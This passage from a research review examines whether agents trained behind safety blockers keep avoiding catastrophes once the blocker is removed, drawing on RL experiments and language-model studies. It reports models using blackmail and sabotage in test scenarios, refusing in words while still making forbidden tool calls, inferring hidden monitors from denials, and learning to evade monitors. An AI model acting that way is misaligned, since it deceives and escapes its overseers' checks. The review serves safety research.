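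The fear model also needs examples of catastrophes, and in these games the agent supplied them by dying. For a true catastrophe, a blocker could supply them instead. For example, a fear model could learn from HIRL's stored vetoes, though it would also learn from any mistaken ones.

Such a fear model could also protect against unlearning. At the fork, a fear model that is certain of the danger would keep the shortcut's value below the road's if λ is greater than 4. But the agent would be avoiding a penalty that is still in force, so this wouldn't be internalised avoidance. If the designers removed the fear model and continued training, the agent could forget or unlearn the avoidance as before.

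### Keeping dangerous examples in memory

A simpler idea is to keep old dangerous examples in the agent's own training data. Designers would probably need to store these examples separately and replay them more often, because a large replay buffer isn't enough by itself. At the later rate in Pong, a buffer of a million observations would contain only about ten catastrophic proposals, and a random batch of 32 would include one about once every 3,000 updates. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also found that Q-learning agents forgot the most with small buffers but did best with intermediate ones, since very large buffers can make learning worse by bringing back outdated experience.

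The evidence that replay prevents forgetting is mixed. Lipton and colleagues found that replaying catastrophic states more often did not improve on ordinary deep Q-learning. They concluded that the agent also needed to learn about the states leading up to a catastrophe. Shen and colleagues found that replaying past correct answers reduced forgetting of reasoning skills in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), replay based on 5% of the safety training data helped language models stay safe while they learned to solve maths problems.

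Replay is less reliable against unlearning, because the old examples contradict the new ones. Suppose a share p of the updates for the shortcut come from stored vetoes worth −5, and the rest come from new tries worth 10. The shortcut's estimated value settles around 10 − 15p, which is below the road's value of 6 only if stored vetoes make up more than about 27% of those updates.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter for robots, a type of blocker, on a large store of past experience that includes unsafe and nearly unsafe moments. One network learns to predict the worst harm that could follow an action, and the filter learns from it which commands to correct. The policy that proposes the commands learns only from the task reward, and the filter stays on when the robot is in use. The stored experience therefore keeps the filter from forgetting, but it doesn't teach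 the policy to avoid harm on its own.

During training, FAITH sometimes switches to a backup policy to add examples of limiting harm to its memory. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these examples with ordinary runs, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 84% in a simple task of keeping a moving point within bounds, and to 98% in a driving task. The 84% is an average of three training runs whose results varied widely. They didn't test discarding old dangerous examples, so the benefit of keeping them is unknown.

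### Freezing all or part of the policy

Freezing the policy prevents forgetting and unlearning, since later experience can no longer change the network. In Pong, freezing reduced the deterministic agent's catastrophic attempts to zero. But it also preserves any fault the policy has at that moment, and the probability of a catastrophic action in Pong sometimes reached 0.3. Designers would need to freeze a copy, test it with the blocker on, and discard it if it still attempted catastrophic actions.

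A frozen agent also can't adapt to a worn motor or a new task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a compromise that lets the network keep learning but discourages changes to the weights that mattered most before. It adds a penalty proportional to

Σ Iᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of a weight, θᵢ is its current value, and Iᵢ is its estimated importance to the earlier behaviour. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies this to robots that learn a safe policy in simulation and then adapt to real hardware.

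Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether agents remember a safety rule when their task changes. In one test, a robot arm learned a series of jobs beside a coffee mug it was not supposed to tip over. With CPO, a standard safe-learning algorithm, violations jumped when the job changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button job returned. The first jump could have happened because the job was unfamiliar, but the arm had already trained on that job before the second jump, so forgetting is a more likely explanation for that one.

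Coursey and colleagues combined EWC with a penalty for violations, and this version avoided the jumps. However, it completed only 14% of its jobs, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that completes few jobs has fewer chances to tip a mug, so the low number of violations is weak evidence of a better memory.

The combination did better on two running robots that had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. On the half-cheetah, its total cost for speeding averaged 393, compared with 496 for CPO, and it earned slightly more reward. On a four-legged robot, its cost was 312, compared with 886 for CPO, and the rewards were almost equal.

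The penalty for violations was essential. Coursey and colleagues also tried an EWC variant that had no such penalty but gave the most protection to weights associated with safe behaviour. On the half-cheetah, where the reward still favoured speeding, its cost was 6,294, not far below the 7,368 of an agent with no safety training.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) replaces the soft penalty on changes with a strict limit. Before further training, it calculates a range of network weights that guarantees the policy stays safe on its original task, then keeps all later updates inside that range. In its experiments, the policy could lose its safe behaviour under either unrestricted learning or ordinary EWC.

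The guarantee covers only the original task. The calculation has to include every safety-critical state, so the method works only in environments with finitely many states and actions. In larger environments, the agent may also be less able to learn something new. *SafeAdapt* suggests that a shield could supply the labels for unsafe actions. The blocker's labels would then still limit what the agent could learn after the blocker was removed.

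## What is known about language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To book a train, for example, it writes the name of a booking tool and the details of the journey, and a separate program carries out this "tool call". A blocker can check the call before it is carried out, much as HIRL's overseer checked each move in Pong. Developers have built many such blockers, but very few researchers have trained an agent with a blocker and then tested it after removing the blocker. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related experiments, in which a model learns to behave as if it had been given a safety instruction even when it hasn't.

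### Guards for tool calls

Some guards apply fixed rules. In an example from *MENTOR* (2026), an agent must check the distance of a journey before booking it. If it tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking, the guard blocks the call and returns the rule with a suggested alternative. A second version is an action mask that sets the probability of unsafe calls to zero while the model is generating its output.

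Other guards are models themselves. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines a guard model as one that assesses the main model's inputs or outputs without modifying it. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) compares each proposed action with the user's request and the current screen. If it vetoes an action, it gives a brief reason, and the agent gets a limited number of tries to propose something else. LlamaFirewall, which *ToolSafe* (2026) uses for comparison, ends the run instead.

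These guards make mistakes too. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, assesses a command to delete every file based on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible.

A safety instruction in the prompt also discourages harmful actions, though it can't stop them. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tried to get six models to retrieve forbidden data, such as patient records. One prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, one encouraged it to use every tool, and one did neither. The share of conversations without a forbidden tool call varied across these prompts by 21 percentage points for the model least sensitive to the wording and 57 for the most sensitive.

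In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a guard model to reduce the average success rate of attacks on agents by 77.3%, while the agents' task performance fell by only 2.8 points. The agents weren't trained with the guard in place, so this comparison measures what the guard catches, not what an agent learns from it.

### Vetoes within a conversation

A language model can respond to a veto without any training, because it can read the reason. *MetaPermit* (2026) compared different kinds of denial in 70 test cases. The agent completed the user's task 50% of the time after a first denial that gave a reason, compared with 32.5% after a bare "Tool call denied". Agents that got reasons also had fewer repeated denials.

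The agents in *RAIL Guard* (2026) revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe call. With so few revisions, the true rate of such switches could still be as high as 9%. This kind of learning lasts only while the denial stays in the conversation, because the network's weights don't change.

Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls equally often whether or not a guard blocked them, and concluded that blocking had no detectable deterrent effect. However, a model had no evidence of the guard until the guard denied a call, and by then the conversation already counted as unsafe. This measure could therefore hardly have detected deterrence, even if each denial had prevented every later attempt.

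### Training on a guard's verdicts

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its agent controls a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded, and usually needs several actions to fix them. A guard simulates each proposed action and vetoes it if it would overload another line or make an existing overload noticeably worse. The researchers also turned the guard's assessments into a training reward and ran the trained agent without the guard. The trained agent scored 0.844, and the untrained model scored 0.778.

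None of the other rewards tested left the agent better than the untrained model once the guard was removed. One was based on the number of overloaded lines, which doesn't reflect how overloaded each line is. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1. Two lines are still overloaded, and the total overload has fallen from 20 to 19.1, but one line is in much greater danger. The guard would veto this action because it checks each line separately.

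This is encouraging, but the improvement is modest, and the test measures whether the agent recovers from a violation, not whether it avoids one. The guard can have a much larger effect. In a separate test without training, the model Qwen3-14B fixed the grid in 1 of 21 episodes on its own and in all 21 with the guard.

### Learning to do without a safety instruction

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a certain text were in its prompt. In the simplest version, the model writes responses with a safety instruction in its prompt, and the researchers delete the instruction before training the model on those responses.

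Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this version in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers generated the examples with added instructions about ethics and transparency, then removed those instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3%.

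Both sets of examples showed the model declining, but those written with the extra instructions contained more reasoning about why. Kutasov and colleagues credit this reasoning for the improvement.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version. The researchers start with a written safety policy and prompt a strong language model to generate requests that would violate it. They then train with two copies of the model they want to improve, a "teacher" with the policy in its prompt and a "student" without it. They keep the requests for which the student most strongly prefers its own response to the teacher's.

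The student writes a response to each request. At every token (a word or part of a word), the training compares the probabilities that the student and teacher give to possible next tokens. It reduces the difference

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives 0.8 to a token that begins a harmful answer and 0.2 to one that begins a refusal, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The difference is about 1.36, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

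Wu and colleagues tested the trained students without the policy. The table shows how often models gave harmful responses, averaged over four sets of harmful requests, two of which used jailbreaks (tricks to get around refusals). The fourth column is for models trained by reinforcement learning on scores from a judge that had the policy.

| Model | Original | Original with policy in prompt | Trained on judge's scores | PolicyAlign |
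|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% | 19.3% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.1% | 11.4% | Not tested | 5.6% |

The students were safer without the policy than the original models were with it. This may be because the training pushes a student towards the teacher's most confident behaviour, so a teacher that usually refuses can produce a student that nearly always refuses. Selecting the most useful training requests also helped, but even when the researchers chose them at random, the 7B student did better on the two jailbreak tests than the original model did with the policy.

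The students also remained fairly helpful. They fully answered 88% to 90% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 92% to 96% for the original models. With the policy in their prompts, the original models answered only 69% to 85%.

Still, these models weren't safe by the standard of a catastrophe blocker. The 7B student never gave a harmful response to the plain harmful requests, but 12% and 15% of attempts in the two jailbreak tests succeeded. The results also don't show whether the policy has become redundant, because Wu and colleagues don't report how the trained students behave with the policy in their prompts.

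### How this differs from learning through vetoes

A PolicyAlign student never has the policy in its prompt, so its situation does not change after training, unlike that of an agent whose blocker is removed. It learns from what the teacher would do in the student's position.

The teacher also provides more information than a flat penalty for one vetoed action. In PolicyAlign, the student gets a signal about each of its 256 most likely tokens, including those it doesn't output. This works only if the teacher can already apply the policy correctly, because the student will learn the teacher's interpretation of the policy even where it is wrong.

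Training on a judge's scores is closer to penalising vetoes, because the model learns from an evaluation of what it has already written. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the resulting avoidance lasted without the judge and was nearly as strong as with PolicyAlign, although the judge-trained models answered only 79% to 86% of the harmless requests. But the judge never had to block anything, because a harmful answer does no damage if nobody outside the training system reads it. A harmful tool call could do damage immediately, so the equivalent training would need simulated tools.

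A guard's explanations could also be distilled into the agent. The teacher would be the agent after it has read why the guard denied a call, and the student would be the same agent before the denial. Wu and colleagues mention an existing method, SDPO, that distils written feedback into a model in a similar way. Applied to a guard's explanations, SDPO might give the agent a lasting lesson from a denial instead of a short-lived one.

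### How far trained avoidance carries

Wu and colleagues tested only single text requests, so their results may not carry over to agents that use tools. Cartagena and Teixeira found that all six models they tested sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the prompt included a safety instruction. In *RAIL Guard*, refusal in text was a good predictor that Claude would also avoid unsafe calls, but a poor one for the other three models.

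A lack of tools in training may be partly to blame. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When Kutasov and colleagues later added descriptions of tools to some of these chats, the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster during training, even though the model had no use for the tools.

Training on cases similar to a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved test results but not the results of separate automated audits for misbehaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

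In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples generalized further. It matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better in the audits. The model learned to avoid blackmail even though none of these examples put the model itself in a tempting situation.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The quality of the reasoning mattered, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19% when they left out a step that rewrote the advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. But the reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole advantage in the audits, because training on the larger set of test-like examples, which contained similar reasoning,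 generalised less well. Changing the situation may also have helped by keeping the model from associating the lesson with only one kind of temptation.

The remaining avoidance can depend on surprising details. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Seven months after the study, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

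In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, however, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark outside the training process and in audits with longer conversations. These audits tested for the failures the training targeted, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' audits covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Avoidance may therefore generalise more easily to new examples of the same harm than to different harms. For a blocker that guards against one catastrophe, generalising to new examples of the same harm matters more.

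It is less clear whether the avoidance survives further training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a harmful shortcut earned reward.

### Recognising the harm and the guard

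A language model has a big advantage over the agents in Pong and Snake because its training text describes deleted databases, stolen records and blackmail. It may therefore be able to infer why a guard vetoed an action, even if it has never seen the consequences. This could help it avoid catastrophic actions it has never tried.

But the model could still learn to avoid the veto instead of the harm, since both lessons fit the same training data. The documents it was trained on earlier may affect which one it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models could end up with different values. Documents that explain the harm a guard's rules are meant to prevent might similarly encourage a model to avoid that harm, although this experiment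 didn't involve vetoes.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction. In one experiment, training on new stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A language model may recognise whether a guard is present. A denial message reveals the guard, and *Causality Laundering* (2026) cites evidence that leading agents can infer hidden monitoring from blocked actions alone. Penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can also teach a model to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. A low attempt rate behind a guard is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a simple game agent.

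A model's written reasoning may not show whether it has noticed the guard. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It would be safer to give the model no clues that the guard exists. In Cartagena and Teixeira's set-up, the prompt and tool descriptions are the same with and without the guard, so a model's first forbidden call can't be a response to a denial. Researchers could train one group of agents with such a guard and another without it, then compare how often each group makes a first forbidden call in new situations with simulated tools and no guard.

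## Should the blocker be removed at all?

Few of the agents in these experiments were fully safe without their blocker, so the simplest response is to leave the blocker on. Many of the researchers who build blockers recommend this. Others want an agent that is safe by itself, either to avoid the costs of running a blocker or to have some protection when it fails.

### The case for a permanent blocker

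HIRL never removes its blocking classifier, partly because agents forget how to avoid catastrophes. The same blocker can also work with different agents. Saunders and colleagues tested their Pong blocker on agents with different networks, and on one with a different learning algorithm, and it stopped every catastrophe. If safety comes from the blocker, designers can replace the agent without redoing their safety work.

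*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* defines safe reinforcement learning as requiring the agent to obey the safety rule during both learning and use. The shield stays on in both phases to correct unsafe actions, so the designers don't have to change the reward.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends, based on its Snake results, keeping a shield on during deployment for all learned policies, including those trained without one. With the strict shield on, the deep Q-learning snakes never lost a test game through a collision, only when the rival finished its apples first.

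The permanent blocker may even need to be stricter than the one used in training, which is the opposite of withdrawing it gradually. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) builds its shield from a model that improves as the agent explores. During training, the shield has to let the agent try unfamiliar actions, or the model would never improve. The final shield blocks any action missing from the model.

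A policy can also perform better because it has a shield to rely on. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. When the researchers disabled the shield and its penalty, the average wait in a pole-balancing task fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, and the cart strayed further. They disabled both together, so the result doesn't show how much the shield alone contributed.

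### The separation theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, published in October 2025, proves that a good enough filter does not reduce performance in the long run, contrary to a common objection to permanent blockers.

The proof starts from the set of states that must never occur. It then defines Ω*, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. A robot that needs one metre to stop and is half a metre from a ledge hasn't failed yet, but it is already outside Ω*. An action is safe if every state it might lead to lies inside Ω*.

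A perfect filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a, and returns the action to carry out. It has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, that every training episode starts inside Ω*, that the environment follows fixed rules, and that rewards are bounded. Behind the filter, the best achievable value of a state satisfies

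V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. The filter turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals alone. Going through all possible proposals therefore produces exactly the set of safe actions. The maximum is the same as if the designers had searched only among safe actions, and because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution.

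If the agent proposes the shortcut at the fork, the filter makes it take the road instead, so both proposals are worth 6. The maximum is also 6 if the designer rules out the shortcut from the start, because only the road is left.

As long as the filter stays on, a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible behind the filter is also within ε of the return of the best policy that never risks failure. The agent doesn't need to be penalized or to know about the filter. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes.

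The filter also gives the agent no reason to learn to be safe without it. At the fork, always proposing the shortcut is just as optimal as always proposing the road while the filter is in place, but it causes a catastrophe every time if the filter is removed.

Designers who keep the filter permanently can still train a policy that doesn't need it. In theory, this doesn't reduce return, because with even a small penalty for each correction, the best policy never needs correcting and still earns 6. In practice there may be a small loss, as in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' quadrotor tests.

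The researchers tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars, or circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter used a learned estimate of danger. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and allowed the action only if the robot could stop.

The filter that checked for a safe stop allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. Policies trained with it earned at least as much reward as those from two methods without a filter, and on the circling task they earned more and learned faster. The filter with the learned estimate let some violations through, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, because even the first may have rejected some safe actions. The paper reports no test of the trained policies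 without their filters.

### Robots that learn to use their filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) extends this approach to competition. Two four-legged robots face each other on a 5.2-metre-long field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The researchers first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on and left it on after training. The reward didn't penalise the filter's corrections, but unnecessary corrections can spoil a move, so a policy that avoids triggering them should win more often.

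In simulated tournaments, these robots won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. The best of four methods without a filter won 56.0% and avoided violations in 84.2%. A real robot also played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a person. It succeeded seven times in each role and committed two safety violations as attacker and one as defender.

With the filter, the robot learned feints and sudden turns earlier in training than with the other methods. The researchers think this is because the filter braked or steadied the robot whenever it got close to danger, which let training focus on winning. Some of those moves may therefore depend on the filter to keep the robot upright, but the researchers never ran the trained policy without it.

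The filter also let through at least one violation in one game out of ten (a safe rate of 90%). That may be good enough in a sport, but not if each violation is a catastrophe.

### When a shield can be discarded

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for agents that may misjudge where they are, such as an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues suggest using the shield during learning: "Once an optimal policy is learned, the shield may be discarded." They add that keeping it is particularly useful if the optimal policy has no safety guarantee.

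The suggestion assumes that an optimal policy is safe without the shield. If "optimal" means getting the most reward in the unshielded environment, this is true only if every catastrophe leads to less total reward than avoiding it. That isn't the case at the fork, because the shortcut gives a reward of 10.

A high score doesn't prove that the agent has found the optimal policy, either. If a task pays 10 for reaching the goal and nothing after a catastrophe, an agent that averages 9.9 may be causing a catastrophe in one of every 100 episodes. Pranger and Könighofer drew the same conclusion from their unshielded agent in the lava environment.

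"Optimal" could instead mean earning the most reward with the shield in place. Scarbro and colleagues' shield is an action mask, so the best policy under it uses only allowed actions. If designers record which action that policy takes in each state, they can remove the mask and get the same behaviour. They can't safely keep only the network's action scores, because a forbidden action may have the highest score.

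Discarding this shield would also remove its protection against misperception. For each image, the shield uses a set of positions that very probably includes the true one, and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them. If an image could show either the centre of the taxiway or its left edge, the shield may rule out steering left. A policy that acts on its single best guess might steer left anyway. Scarbro and colleagues analysed agents only with a shield in place, so they have no results on discarding it.

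Their results do show a drawback to keeping the blocker. When they required more certainty about the aircraft's position, the set of candidate positions grew, and the aircraft got stuck more often because no action was acceptable in all of them. They suggest that it could then halt, take another reading or alert a person.

Other researchers value agents that don't depend on the blocker, but they don't propose discarding it. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs its blocker to behave safely and successfully. They ranked their training methods by how well the agents performed without a blocker, and warned that training with one always carries some risk of dependence. Carr and colleagues likewise expected that agents would prove "overly reliant" on a shield if it suddenly disappeared.

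### Unplanned removal

Even a permanent blocker can stop working if a sensor fails, a program crashes, or an answer arrives too late. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculating the risks up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average, but about three seconds in the worst case. If the snake has to choose within a second and the answer is late, it makes that choice without a shield.

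How much a blocker's failures matter depends on how often the policy needs correcting. Suppose a blocker fails at random on one step in 10,000, or 100 steps in every million. In one of Sun and colleagues' environments, the filter corrected a silently filtered robot on 32% of steps. At that rate, the robot would make about 32 uncorrected moves in a million steps. Their S-3PO method reduced corrections to 0.6% of steps, which would leave fewer than one uncorrected move.

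The separation theorem favours the most permissive filter available, which can make an outage more dangerous. The delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and needs one metre to stop. A perfect filter lets it drive towards a ledge until it is one metre away, then brakes. If the filter misses one 0.1-second step at that point, the robot has only 0.8 metres left and goes over. The paper proves that outside Ω*, no fixed policy is guaranteed to avoid failure. A filter that brakes half a metre earlier could miss two steps and still stop the robot in time, but it would also reject some safe actions.

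Internalised avoidance still matters if the blocker stays on, because the blocker can fail. The agent needs less of it, though, since its own avoidance only has to last until the blocker recovers or someone stops the agent. A policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe per hour might be unfit to run without the blocker, but its risk during a six-minute outage would be about 0.1%, if the danger is spread evenly over time.

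Designers could also make the agent stop whenever the blocker fails to respond. This would work for a delivery robot on a pavement, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop. Designers could test for the remaining risk in simulation by freezing the policy, switching off the blocker at unexpected moments and counting the catastrophes that follow. Ordinary tests without a blocker leave it off from the start of each episode, so they can miss the danger of losing it halfway through a risky manoeuvre.

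A blocker that is running but makes mistakes is a harder problem. Suppose a policy proposes a catastrophic action in 1% of episodes, and the blocker misses one such action in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, a catastrophe happens in one episode in 100,000. But an agent that has learned caution only from vetoes has learned where this blocker intervenes, so its mistakes are likely to be related to the blocker's. The Road Runner agent died in the way that its blocker failed to recognise. To provide a second layer of protection, the policy needs another source of information about danger.

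### Adding the blocker after training

Simulated accidents are one such source. An agent could train in a simulator without a blocker, learn from the catastrophes it causes there, and get a blocker only when it is deployed. The main drawback is that the blocker may disrupt a policy trained without it.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared agents that had a shield throughout with agents that got one only after training. Across five simulated control problems, the agents that had it throughout performed better. In one problem, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The agent that got its shield late had an average penalty of 11,371, compared with 6,912 for the agent that had it throughout.

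Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn an unsafe strategy, which a shield added later keeps interrupting. They also tried optimising the choice among allowed actions at each interruption. This lowered the cost only to 10,768, probably because the rest of the policy stayed the same.

*Turning Safety into Competence* made a similar comparison by adding its filter to four policies after they had been trained. The table shows the results for a version of the game with one attacker and one defender.

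| Training method | Wins without filter | Wins with filter added | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

The late filter made three of the four policies safer, but three of the four won less often with it. Policies that trained with the filter won 77.5% of their games and were safe in 87.9%. In the version where both robots attack, the late filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

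Agents sometimes do just as well when the shield is added only after training. In Snake, a deep Q-learning agent that trained without a shield and was then given one did as well as the agent that trained with a silent shield. A simpler Q-learning agent did much worse when the shield was added late, winning 54 of 100 games compared with 96. Its only input was the distance to the next apple, so it couldn't learn to predict collisions, and the penalties for them probably distorted what it learned about apples.

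The conflict should shrink as the agent learns to avoid danger by itself, because the blocker will intervene less often. Designers could also train the agent further with the blocker on, so that the agent adapts to it before going into use. This might teach the agent to depend on the blocker, but a penalty for each correction could discourage that. None of these three studies tried that sequence.
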